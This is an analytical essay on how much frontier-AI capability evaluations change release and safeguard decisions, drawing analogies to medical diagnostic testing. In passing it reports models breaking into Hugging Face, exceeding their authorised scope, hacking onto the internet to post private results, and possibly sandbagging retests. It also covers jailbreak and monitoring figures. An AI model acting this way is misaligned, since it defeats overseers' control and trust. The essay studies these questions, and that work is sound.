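Haiku 5.5, a small model that Anthropic released in October, got the same safeguards as Opus 5 after automated tests alone. Unexpectedly, it made better predictions than either Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 on part of a test about RNA sequences. The result didn't change the decision, because the model had trouble using its predictions to design new sequences and was weaker than Opus 5 on most other tests.

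### Two contrasting cases

OpenAI also released open-weight models in 2025, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't make people use its classifier when they run such a model on their own computers. It also can't recall the copies if someone later discovers a dangerous ability, so its main remaining safeguard is not to publish the weights.

That makes the capability evaluation far more important. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, so its decision to publish suggests it judged these models to be below High. A worrying result could have stopped the release. A mistake would also be permanent, whereas Anthropic could have added ASL-3 protections to Sonnet 4 at any time if new tests had shown it needed them.

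The other contrast is GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved its planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Those tests measured alignment (how the model tends to behave) rather than capability (what it can do).

A more capable model can behave better in alignment tests. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI placed tempting targets around a set of very hard hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of tests, while the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a test can still stop the successor of a Critical model, but alignment tests stopped it, so adding it to the table would make capability evaluations look more influential than they were.

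### Which changes are common, and which are rare?

Both of the clear moves to stricter precautions concern cybersecurity, probably because of the safeguards developers already had. Anthropic had protected its top models against biological misuse since Opus 4, so another worrying biology score would usually have required only safeguards the model was getting anyway. In cybersecurity, models improved so quickly that the existing safeguards no longer seemed sufficient. The tests were useful because developers could still take stronger precautions, as in the earlier example of adding a stronger option.

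In both cases, the developer mainly limited who could use the model or its strongest features, which was quicker than building a more precise classifier.

No row shows a developer removing safeguards from a model because a capability evaluation had cleared it. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 don't count because Anthropic decided not to add safeguards, rather than removing existing ones. Anthropic did loosen Fable 5's biology classifier, but that doesn't count either because it still considered the model dangerous. Removal may be rare partly because developers worry more about missing a danger than about keeping a needless safeguard. They also gain little from removing a safeguard if they expect the next model to need the same protection a few months later.

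The list is far from a random sample, because holding back a powerful model attracts much more attention than deciding that a minor one needs nothing new. Counting every release would probably add many decisions that evaluations didn't change, and perhaps a few that they made less strict. All ten rows also come from two companies and rely largely on those companies' own explanations.

### Did the companies choose the safeguards first?

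A sceptic could argue that these companies decide on the safeguards and then use the evaluation to justify them. Opus 4 fits this well, because Anthropic chose stronger protection before it knew whether the model needed it. ChatGPT agent also fits, because OpenAI released it a month after setting out its biology plans. The phrase "cannot rule out" also makes it easy to reach a conclusion chosen in advance, since it is true of nearly any strong model.

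The best reply is that earlier tests prompted Anthropic to prepare the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had found that Sonnet 3.7 did somewhat better than its predecessors on tasks related to biological weapons, and that people in its trials got some help from the model. The company cites the results on those tasks, along with the general pace of progress, as reasons it began to prepare. Sonnet 3.7's evaluation did not change that model's own safeguards, but it may have helped to get ASL-3 ready in time for Opus 4.

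This is a fair point, but it is hard to say how much credit the tests deserve. Anyone who followed ordinary benchmarks in early 2025 could have guessed that the next model would be considerably better at biology. The point also becomes weaker with each new model, because a developer builds its first set of classifiers only once.

The sceptical argument is weaker for cybersecurity. If Anthropic had chosen suitable safeguards for Mythos Preview in advance, it could have released the model to everyone in April and started earning money from it. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Such delays are expensive, and they suggest that the findings required stronger safeguards than the companies had ready.

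The release of Sonnet 4 is also some evidence against the sceptic's view that evaluations don't change release decisions. Anthropic released it on the same day as Opus 4, which had ASL-3 protections, and could have applied those protections to Sonnet 4 as well. It chose not to, and the most obvious difference between the two models was their test results. But leaving the classifiers off was also cheaper and more convenient for customers, so the results may not have been the only reason.

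## What do evaluations add when the required safeguards stay the same?

Most of the biology capability evaluations in these release decisions did not change which safeguards the model got. They could still be useful, because safeguards sometimes fail and don't cover every way a model can cause harm, and because people outside the company may act on the results. But these benefits justify a test only if no cheaper source of information could provide them.

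### A blood test that no longer decides who is treated

HIV care has been through a similar change. The virus destroys CD4 cells, a type of white blood cell, so a CD4 count shows how badly the virus has damaged a patient's immune system. Doctors used to use the count to decide who got antiretroviral drugs. Until 2010, the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended starting treatment when the count fell below 200 cells per cubic millimetre of blood. It then raised the threshold in steps, and in September 2015 it recommended treating everyone with HIV as soon as possible after diagnosis.

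Under that advice, a patient's CD4 count doesn't affect whether they should get the drugs. WHO still recommends the test before treatment starts because patients with counts below 200 have "advanced HIV disease" and need extra care. This includes screening for other serious infections, medicines to prevent them, and more help keeping to the treatment. Stronger preventive treatment reduces deaths among the most severely affected patients, according to *High performance of point-of-care rapid tests for advanced HIV disease diagnosis*.

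Clinics did fewer CD4 counts anyway. *Trends in CD4 and viral load testing 2005 to 2018* (Zaniewski, Dao Ostinelli and colleagues, 2020) covers 502,456 adults in six southern African countries. The share who had a CD4 count when they started treatment fell from 78.1% in 2008 to 38.0% in 2017, then rose to 52.2% in 2018. The 2015 advice can't explain the whole decline, which began years earlier. PEPFAR, the main American HIV programme, moved money from CD4 counts to tests of how well the drugs are working only in 2018, so that decision can't explain the decline either.

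Of the patients clinics tested in 2018, 23.5% had advanced disease. If it was equally common among untested patients, about 112 of every 1,000 people starting treatment had advanced disease that no CD4 count had revealed. Doctors can look for symptoms instead, which is cheaper, but many people with advanced disease have few or no symptoms. Rangaraj and Ford (2026), in *Simplifying CD4 Testing to Support Advanced HIV Disease Care*, put AIDS-related deaths in 2025 at about 570,000, almost all among people with advanced disease.

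The CD4 count is still valuable because a low result calls for specific care that the patient wouldn't otherwise get. The count does little good where clinics don't provide that care, and *Challenges in implementing the WHO-recommended package of care for advanced HIV disease* found that clinics often fell short. By comparison, AI developers' policies give less guidance on what to do when a flagged model turns out to be much more capable than its predecessor but still below the next threshold.

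### When safeguards sometimes fail

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks, which override safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some risk therefore remains after a developer adds safeguards, and a simple formula shows why it depends on capability:

expected loss = attempts × chance of getting past the safeguards × added harm per success.

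A "success" here means getting past the safeguards. The added harm is an average, since many people who get that far would still fail to build a weapon.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a year to misuse a model, 2% of them get past its classifiers, and each success adds 1 unit of harm. The expected loss is 2 units a year. The developer then releases a much more capable successor with the same classifiers. The success rate is still 2%, but each success now adds 50 units of harm, so the expected loss rises to 100. To keep it at 2, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to 0.04%.

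A safeguard test measures that chance and would find no difference between the two models. Only a capability evaluation could show that a 2% failure rate had become far less acceptable. The developer could then add stronger safeguards, although the rule that flagged both models doesn't require them.

A 0.04% failure rate is much harder to demonstrate than a 2% one. If red-teamers' attempts are independent and none succeeds, they need about 150 attempts to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%, but about 7,500 to be equally confident that it is below 0.04%. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can share it.

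Multiplying averages can also understate the loss, because the people best at getting past classifiers may also be the best at using the answers. If the 2% who get through would each do five times as much harm as the average attacker, the loss is five times what the formula gives using the average attacker's harm.

A bigger problem is that capability evaluations don't produce figures like "fifty-fold". For example, the 95% interval from Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is consistent with anything from no added success to 1.62 times the rate without AI. A developer could use the upper end to decide how strong its safeguards should be, but would still have to guess how success at laboratory tasks translates into harm.

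A developer that makes its safeguards as strong as it can for every model has less use for this information. But stricter classifiers block more harmless requests and take more work, so every developer stops short of the strongest safeguards it could build. Results from a similar model may be enough to decide how strict to be. For example, biology red-teamers rated Mythos 5.1 no higher than Mythos 5, so a failure rate that was acceptable for the older model was probably still acceptable for the newer one. Monitoring after release is a poor substitute here because developers can count attempts and some of the breaches, but can see the added harm only after somebody has caused it.

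### From safeguard tests to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI researchers helped write, offers a more detailed way to estimate the remaining risk. Its example is a model that capability evaluations have already shown to be dangerous. The paper considers novices with less than $30,000 who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and it treats safeguards as a way to slow them down.

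Red-teamers first try to get the safeguarded model to answer a set of dangerous requests, and the developer records how long this takes them. It adds time for banned accounts, which a separate team measures, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have less time to look for jailbreaks. The developer then adds the total to the time that the attack would take with an unprotected model. If an attacker makes Q dangerous requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

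chance of success with safeguards after r/Q + E(r) days = chance of success without safeguards after r/Q days.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making attacks take longer, so more attackers give up. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, nobody can succeed without AI, and an attacker needs 300 answers for a 10% chance of success. At 10 requests a day, this takes 30 days with an unprotected model. If 40% of attackers will spend that long, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.4 a year. If evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, and only 5% will spend 90 days, the expected number falls to 0.05 a year.

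Now suppose a more capable model needs only 150 requests to give the attacker the same chance. With the same safeguards, the attack takes 15 days plus 30 days of evasion, or 45 days in total. If 25% of attackers will spend that long, the expected number of successful attacks rises to 0.25 a year, five times as many as before. To get back to 0.05, the developer would have to make each evasion take half a day instead of a fifth of a day.

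A safeguard test alone can't produce this estimate, because it doesn't measure how much an attacker gains from each answer. But most of the other inputs are experts' guesses, and Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that being too cautious about each input could amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. Comparisons between two models are more reliable than absolute figures, because the number of attempts and the damage per successful attack affect both estimates equally and cancel out.

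The method also shows how quickly a developer has to respond when its safeguards fail. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly appears, and the risk exceeds the acceptable limit three months later. A developer that repairs its safeguards or restricts access within a month is therefore fast enough. If the jailbroken model could help someone cause a disaster within days, a month would be too slow. A capability evaluation can thus help the developer decide how many people to keep on call and when to shut off access, even if it doesn't change the classifiers.

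Safeguards have become harder to get past. The time AISI's red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That is about a 40-fold increase. If the chance of getting past the safeguards had fallen by the same factor, the drop would nearly offset a fifty-fold rise in the harm from each success. But several hours is not much to someone who plans to spend weeks on an attack, especially if the same jailbreak works for every later request.

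### Results before and after safeguards

In early 2025, developers mostly argued that a model was safe because it couldn't do dangerous things. Lawrence Chan of METR told the news site Transformer that once models had dangerous capabilities, developers would have to argue instead that their countermeasures work (*The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*). Developers have largely made that shift for flagged models, which raises the question of whether anything besides the safeguard test still matters.

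Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) disagree in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, arguing that developers should report what a model can do without safeguards as well as how it behaves with them. Their survey found that companies rarely reported both. OpenAI did so for its o1 model, while Anthropic mostly reported results without safeguards and Google mostly reported results with them.

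They illustrated their argument with four models, all now old. Because they had no access to unprotected versions, they estimated the models' dangerous knowledge using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions, worded mildly enough that the models almost never refused. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each model complied.

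| Model | Correct answers | Dangerous requests it complied with | What Bowen and colleagues would conclude if 60% correct were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% | Release may be safe if the weights are secure |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Strengthen the safeguards before release |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% | May be safe even with public weights |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% | May be safe even with public weights |

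o1 would have been grouped with Claude and Gemini on the basis of a safeguard test alone, and with GPT-4o on the basis of a capability evaluation alone.

The conclusions depend heavily on the limit, which *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calls arbitrary. If the limit were 80% correct, all four models might be suitable for release, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would be a warning mainly about its successors. The compliance figures are also imprecise. If a model complied with 5 of the 39 requests, the 95% interval for its true rate would be roughly 5% to 27%. The figures also come from plain requests, so they don't show how well the models would resist a determined jailbreaker.

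Bowen and colleagues give two reasons to measure what a model could do without its safeguards, even if those safeguards reliably block dangerous requests. They are replying to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety. The first reason is that developers have to plan for the safeguards failing. The second is that the capability result bears on other decisions, such as whether to publish the weights or let customers retrain the model. The second reason is a good one for testing a flagged model if the developer is seriously considering either step. The result changes less for a company that will keep the weights secret and restrict retraining anyway.

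Testing without safeguards also requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and keeping one is risky. Bowen and colleagues thought strict security could manage that risk. But the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 included a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails, which OpenAI was using to test cyber capabilities, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

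### Theft and use inside the company

Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't have to get past its classifiers. In the illustrative case with an added harm of 50, if the developer reduces each attempt's chance of getting past the classifiers to 0.04%, the expected loss from 100 attempts is 2. A 4% chance that one attacker steals the weights and misuses them once would add another 2. As the classifiers improve, theft makes up a larger share of the remaining risk.

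METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that somebody could steal a model's weights before release, that employees could misuse a powerful model before the public knows it exists, and that the model could pursue goals of its own while the company trains or uses it. METR considers testing before release necessary but not sufficient. A company can withdraw a released model, but the risk of theft begins once the model is trained. METR therefore wants developers to forecast capabilities before training and to test for dangerous ones before staff use a model widely.

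If better security takes longer to build than the model takes to train, even an early test comes too late, so the developer has to rely on forecasts. Results from earlier models help with those forecasts, which is a reason to test some flagged models but not necessarily every one.

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra shows how a capability finding can affect a model's use inside a company. Before the finding, OpenAI monitored training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Afterwards it monitored every use of Astra with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI aims for the system to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the concern is a likely breach of a critical security boundary, and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI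 expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the use it covers, so knowing which models need it is useful. But OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools, so the result of a new evaluation no longer affects whether a model gets this protection.

Safeguard tests can replace some of what capability evaluations still add. OpenAI tests its sealed research systems by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside them. If the models fail, the company has direct evidence about its containment without first estimating their general hacking ability. That evidence is weaker if a model could try harder in a real attempt than it did in the test.

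Monitoring can also reveal problems that evaluations miss. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some of its staff a model trained for long tasks and saw failures that its pre-deployment evaluations hadn't captured. The company paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations. In one incident, Transformer reports, the model had instructions to keep its benchmark results private but hacked its way onto the internet and posted them publicly. Monitoring found the problem only after the model had acted. That delay may be tolerable when a benchmark score leaks, but not when weights are stolen, because the company can't get them back.

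### Warning defenders

An evaluation can help people who have no say in the developer's safeguards. METR gives the example of image generators: if people know that a model can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene, they can be more suspicious of pictures they see online, even if the developer's product refuses to make deceptive ones. Similarly, a software company that learns how well new models find flaws can start fixing its own code sooner.

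Some of these warnings concern other people's safeguards. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents could rebuild biological AI tools from limited published information. The makers of such tools sometimes protect them by restricting access. Those restrictions are less effective if anyone with a good coding agent can make a copy, so a result about a general coding model can matter to a laboratory that has never used the model.

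A warning is useful only if people receive it early enough and can act on the information in it. If a developer publishes a result on release day, defenders get no time to prepare before the release. Publishing earlier or in more detail could also help attackers, so some results should go only to governments or to the organisations that need to prepare.

Defenders also rarely need a separate result for every model. They need to know roughly what the best models can do, and a recent evaluation of a similar model from another company may be enough. AISI reports that performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that rate, a four-month-old result would understate the current level by about 30%. Such a result may be accurate enough for a hospital deciding whether to replace old software, but not for a developer whose model is close to a threshold.

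### Improving later triggers

Capability evaluations of flagged models can also show whether the trigger for requiring safeguards is sensible. For instance, if a developer safeguards every successor to a dangerous model, evaluations might show that its small models are consistently harmless, and it could stop flagging them. Safeguard tests can't show this, because a classifier can work perfectly on a model that never needed it. A clean record after release can't show it either.

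Testing flagged models can reveal the trigger's false alarms, but not the dangerous models it misses. Finding those requires testing models that it doesn't flag. A developer with a limited budget might learn more by testing some of its unflagged models than by testing another flagged one. HIV programmes face similar choices about which tests to fund. PEPFAR kept paying for some CD4 counts in countries where more than 10% of patients start treatment with advanced disease, but it is hard to identify those countries when many patients go untested.

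## How could the marginal contribution be measured?

Researchers can estimate what capability evaluations add by measuring how often test results change developers' decisions and checking separately whether the results were right. Releasing models with and without evaluations and comparing the harm that follows won't work, because severe harm is rare and because safeguards prevent the harm that would show which models were dangerous.

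### Why outcomes after release can't settle it

Suppose a dangerous model released without safeguards has a 1% chance each year of leading to a catastrophe. If testers wrongly clear 20 such models and developers release them all without safeguards, there is still an 82% chance that the first year passes without a catastrophe, which is the same record that perfect tests would probably have produced.

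Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly by learning from accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave little chance to learn this way.

The second problem is that a good predictor of harm looks worse than it is when doctors act on it and prevent the harm. Medical statisticians call this the treatment paradox. *External validation of QUiPP App in three independent European cohorts* (Fischer, Bos and colleagues, 2025) tested an app that predicts premature birth. A short cervix is a strong warning sign, so doctors may treat women who have one with progesterone, which lowers the risk. Some of these women then don't give birth early, which makes cervical length look like a weaker predictor. Fischer and colleagues think this could explain why,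 in a group of patients from five countries, the app had an AUC of only 0.73 with cervical length alone, compared with 0.84 when it also used a protein test. They may be wrong about the cause, because cervical length alone reached 0.80 at a Belgian hospital where 61% of the women received progesterone, though those patients differed in other ways too.

Effective safeguards could make an accurate capability evaluation look too pessimistic. Suppose an evaluation correctly implies that a model without safeguards would lead to a serious attack in 10% of years. If safeguards stop nine in ten attacks, attacks occur in only 1% of years, and the estimate appears ten times too high. *Accounting for treatment use when validating a prognostic model* describes the same error in medicine, where a sound estimate of untreated risk appears too high if some patients received an effective treatment.

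Acting on a record of no misuse can be dangerous if safeguards produced that record. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) discusses an algorithm that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as unlikely to die. These patients had probably survived because hospitals treated them intensively, so doctors who relied on the rating to send similar patients home would have put them at risk. A developer that removes a model's classifiers because nobody has misused the model may be making the same mistake.

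Researchers can sometimes adjust for treatment. *Prediction of complications in early-onset pre-eclampsia (PREP)* included drug treatments among its predictors and counted early delivery as an outcome. An AI developer could similarly count blocked attacks as well as successful ones. But adjusting for treatment can mislead. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a 75-year-old smoker whose estimated five-year risk of cardiovascular disease is 15% if she takes blood-pressure drugs and 11% if she doesn't. The difference probably arises because people who take the drugs tend to have health problems that the model leaves out. Developers likewise put their strictest safeguards on their most capable models, so a simple comparison could make safeguards look harmful.

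### What a changed decision can show

Trials that follow patients from a new test to their final health are rarely feasible in medicine either, so researchers often measure whether the test changes treatment. In *Using patient management as a surrogate for patient health outcomes*, Staub, Lord and colleagues (2012) accept this measure only on the assumptions that the test improves accuracy and that the changes in treatment help patients. The second assumption can fail. MRI finds breast tumours that other scans miss, and some women have more extensive surgery as a result, but a randomised trial found that adding MRI did not reduce repeat operations.

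Many studies of medical tests don't examine how using the results affects treatment. Tripathy and Patel (2026), in *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, reviewed 42 studies of blood markers in heart patients. None of the studies randomised patients according to a marker result, so they could not recommend using any marker to guide treatment. A table of benchmark scores has a similar gap, because it doesn't show what anyone did differently because of the scores.

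The first two designs below measure how often evaluations change decisions. The other two help show whether the evaluations were right.

### A before-and-after study

In a before-and-after study, the people responsible for a release decide twice:

1. Before any capability results arrive, they write down the safeguards, access limits and release date they would choose if there were no evaluation. They also write down what they would do after a worrying, a reassuring and an inconclusive result.
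2. They send this plan to someone outside the team, so that they can't revise it later.
3. They see the results and make the real decision.
4. They record each difference from the plan and the reason for it.

Doctors have used the same steps to study PET scans, which can reveal cancers. *How [18F]-FDG-PET/CT Affects Clinical Management of Patients with Germ Cell Tumors* asked doctors what they would do without the scan, then repeated the questions once they had the findings. In *Impact of FDG-PET findings on decisions regarding patient management strategies*, investigators faxed their plans to a data centre before the scan. *18F-fluorocholine PET/CT in patients with occult biochemical recurrence of prostate cancer* added an independent assessor, who used follow-up data to judge whether changes in treatment had been right. According to Staub and colleagues, PET changed the decision about whether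 to treat for more than a third of patients in a large American registry.

For a flagged model, the required safeguards will be in both the plan and the final decision. The study therefore has to record the choices that remain open, such as whether to add stronger classifiers and who gets access first.

The main weakness is that the plan may be unreliable. Staub and colleagues warn that doctors may be less careful with a plan they know they can revise. A developer could also write a lax plan and credit the test for precautions that ordinary caution would have led to anyway, or write a very strict plan and credit the test for every relaxation.

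Meads and Davenport (2009), in *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies*, note that such studies tend to favour the new test, which makes a finding of no benefit more convincing. They had reviewed 24 before-after studies of brain scans for people with psychosis. The scans found little unexpected that would change treatment, and British guidance advised against scanning everyone with a first episode. If a before-after study of AI releases found that evaluations changed very few release decisions, that would likewise be fairly good evidence that they add little to those decisions.

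With this design, it is hard to separate the effect of the test results from that of other news that arrives meanwhile. For example, OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 after both a worrying evaluation of Astra and the attack on Hugging Face.

### A second panel that decides without the results

A second panel can deal with that problem. For each release, the developer randomly assigns a group of qualified people to two panels. Both panels get the same file on the model, including its training compute, general benchmark scores, planned safeguards and any recent incidents, but only one also gets the capability results. The panels decide separately on the same day, and the developer follows the decision of the panel that saw the results. Because other news affects both panels, the difference between their decisions is a better estimate of what the results contributed.

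The nearest medical equivalent is a randomised trial. Staub and colleagues describe one in which some surgical patients get a bedside blood-clotting test and others don't, and researchers compare how many in each group receive plasma. With AI, both panels can consider the same model, so no model has to go untested.

The panel that doesn't see the evaluation results may be careless, because nobody will act on its decision. Two panels would also sometimes disagree even if they had the same information. If that happened for 10% of models, 20 releases would produce about two disagreements by chance. The developer can estimate this rate by occasionally giving both panels the full results. It also has to keep the results from leaking to the uninformed panel, which is easier if the panel is made up of outsiders rather than the developer's own staff.

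Panels can also consider hypothetical results. If a panel would choose the same safeguards after an extremely worrying result as after an entirely reassuring one, the real test is unlikely to change its decision. A developer could learn this before paying for the test, although people may react more strongly to a real result than to a hypothetical one.

### Human trials that include cleared models

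Neither panel can show whether the evaluation was right about the model. Researchers could test this with trials in which novices attempt safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Running these trials only for models with worrying results would create verification bias.

Suppose 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test flags 16 of them along with 8 harmless models. If researchers check only the 24 flagged models, they won't find the 4 dangerous models the test missed, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100% instead of 80%. Its specificity will appear to be zero instead of 90%, because every harmless model they check is a false alarm.

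Meads and Davenport used a quality checklist that covers whether all patients, or a random selection, had the definitive test. Researchers could follow this by checking all 24 models with worrying results and a random 19 of the 76 that the test cleared. On average, those 19 would include one of the four missed models. Counting each of the 19 four times gives the right sensitivity and specificity on average. But there is a 31% chance that the sample includes none of the missed models, in which case the test would again appear to catch every dangerous model.

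Each trial compares a control group with novices who use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. The assessors shouldn't know which participants used the model or how it scored in the evaluation. Each model needs its own group of novices. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants could use models from three companies, so the trial can't show which model, if any, was dangerous.

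Several models can share a control group, so testing four models takes five groups instead of eight. Five groups of 77 people for eight weeks is still about 3,100 person-weeks. A trial of this size could miss a doubling of novices' success, so it is not a definitive test of danger.

### Retesting released models

Retesting is much cheaper. The developer keeps a copy of every model it cleared and retests each one every year, using the newest methods and the original cut-off. If a model now exceeds the cut-off, the first test may have missed something, as happened when better software revealed GPT-4 Turbo's ability to exploit flaws.

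If a model scores higher on a later test with techniques that already existed at its release, the original testers could have found the ability. If it scores higher only with new tools, the model may have become more dangerous since then. Stelling and colleagues note that better supporting software can create a need for new safeguards even when the model hasn't changed. The developer should act on either finding, but only the first is evidence that the original test fell short.

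Retesting gives only a minimum count of missed dangers, because the newer methods may also fail, and a model that underperformed on purpose may do so again. It also can't identify false alarms, since another low score doesn't prove a model harmless. To find out whether a missed danger affected the release, the developer has to check it against the release plan and decision from that time. The miss may have made no difference if the model kept its required safeguards.

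### Estimating the added value without a definitive test

When there is no definitive test, a statistical model can treat the true answer as unknown and infer it from how often two imperfect tests agree. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* (Ling, Pai and colleagues, 2014) shows how to do this. For AI, the first "test" would be the baseline rule and the second would be the capability evaluation.

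Let π be the share of models that are dangerous. The rule has sensitivity s₁ and specificity c₁, and the evaluation has s₂ and c₂. If their errors are independent, the share of models with both a flag and a worrying result is

π s₁ s₂ + (1 − π)(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂).

Similar formulas give the shares for the other three combinations. Because the four shares must add up to 100%, the data provide only three independent facts about five unknowns, so very different values can fit the same data. Of the 1,000 invented models in the earlier example, 176 were flagged and had a worrying result, 324 were flagged and had a reassuring one, 64 were unflagged and had a worrying one, and 436 were unflagged and had a reassuring one. Both columns below fit those counts.

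| | As in the earlier example | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 200 | 400 |
| Rule's sensitivity and specificity | 90% and 60% | 73% and 66% |
| Evaluation's sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 90% | 60% and 100% |
| Dangerous models that gain safeguards under the add-only rule | 16 | 64 |
| Harmless models that gain safeguards under the add-only rule | 48 | 0 |

A developer with this record couldn't tell whether its evaluation had protected 16 dangerous models or 64. A Bayesian analysis can distinguish between such possibilities only with outside information. The researcher specifies plausible ranges, called priors, for at least two of the five unknowns and combines them with the counts.

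Ling and colleagues applied this to latent tuberculosis, which has no definitive test. They compared an older skin test with a newer blood test in 719 health workers in India and 1,218 in Portugal, and took their priors from earlier research. The skin test gives many false positives in Portugal, where many workers had been vaccinated after infancy. Diagnosing only people who were positive on both tests raised the estimated share of correct diagnoses there from 61% to 82%. In India, the same rule lowered it from 85% to 78%, while diagnosing anyone positive on either test raised it to 94%. The skin test made different mistakes in the two countries, so the blood test was most useful for removing false diagnoses in Portugal and for adding missed ones in India.

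The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. If the two tests tend to make the same mistakes, there are seven unknowns, and the researcher needs priors for at least four. In one simulation by Ling and colleagues, wrongly assuming that the tests' mistakes were independent gave an estimated improvement in discrimination of 0.41, when the true value was 0.24. A compute threshold and a capability evaluation could easily make the same mistakes, for instance if both miss small models with specialised training.

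Treating an uncertain accuracy figure as exact can also make estimates falsely precise. When Ling and colleagues fixed the older test's accuracy at slightly wrong values, none of their 95% intervals contained the true added value. When they instead used wide priors centred on the same wrong values, their estimates were about as biased, but nearly all the intervals contained the true value.

Tuberculosis researchers could base their priors on many earlier studies, but AI developers would have to get theirs from human trials, retests and expert judgement. With only 20 models, the result would mostly reflect those priors. This method is still better than judging the evaluation by how often it agrees with the existing rule because, as Ling and colleagues point out, treating the older test as correct amounts to assuming that the new one adds nothing.

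### How much can 20 releases show?

Even a perfect record of decisions would leave a lot of uncertainty, because there are so few releases. The table shows which true rates of changed decisions are consistent with various records, assuming the releases are independent and have the same true rate.

| Releases | Changed decisions | 95% limits for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | Up to 14% (one-sided) |
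| 20 | 1 | 0.1% to 25% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9% |

One changed decision in 20 may not even be enough to tell whether testing is worth its cost. In the earlier invented case, safeguarding a dangerous model was worth 95 and a test cost 0.5. If every change correctly adds safeguards to a dangerous model, testing is worth its cost when it changes more than about 0.5% of decisions. The interval from 0.1% to 25% includes rates well below that threshold and rates almost 50 times as high.

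To show with 95% confidence that evaluations change fewer than 5% of decisions, a developer would need 59 releases in a row without a changed decision. At five releases a year, that would take almost 12 years, by which time its models and tests would have changed completely. Developers could pool their records, but they use different tests and start from different baseline rules. Asking more panels about the same 20 models would reduce the noise in the decisions about those models without showing much about future ones.

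### What a developer would have to publish

For outsiders to estimate an evaluation's marginal contribution at all, a developer would have to publish at least five things for every release, including those where nothing changed:

- the plan before testing, with the safeguards it would choose without the evaluation and after each kind of result
- the result, including the cut-offs and any inconclusive findings
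- the decision
- the reason for any change from the plan, including reasons unrelated to the test
- the cost of the test in staff time, computing, delay and any harm done

No developer appears to publish all five. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives results, several cut-offs, the decision and much of the reasoning, but not the cost or a plan fixed before testing. Anthropic described an earlier plan for Opus 4, but did so when explaining the final decision. OpenAI's account of Astra explains the findings and the stricter controls and mentions some of the delays, but doesn't describe what the company would have done without the tests.

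Companies' general safety policies can't replace a plan for each release. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria, with results from 8% to 34%. They found the commitments too vague for anyone to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept them. Some companies have rewritten their policies since then, so the scores are out of date, but when a company writes that it "may consider" a measure, readers still can't tell what its baseline rule is.

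California could help close this gap. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in developers' frameworks among the choices that will shape for years how the state manages AI risk. If a developer promised in its framework to record a plan before each evaluation, SB 53 would require it to do so.

Revealing the plan before release could help attackers or competitors, so a company could instead give it to an auditor or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the text. The company can't write an unbiased plan once it knows the test's result, but it can probably work out the test's cost later from payroll and computing records.
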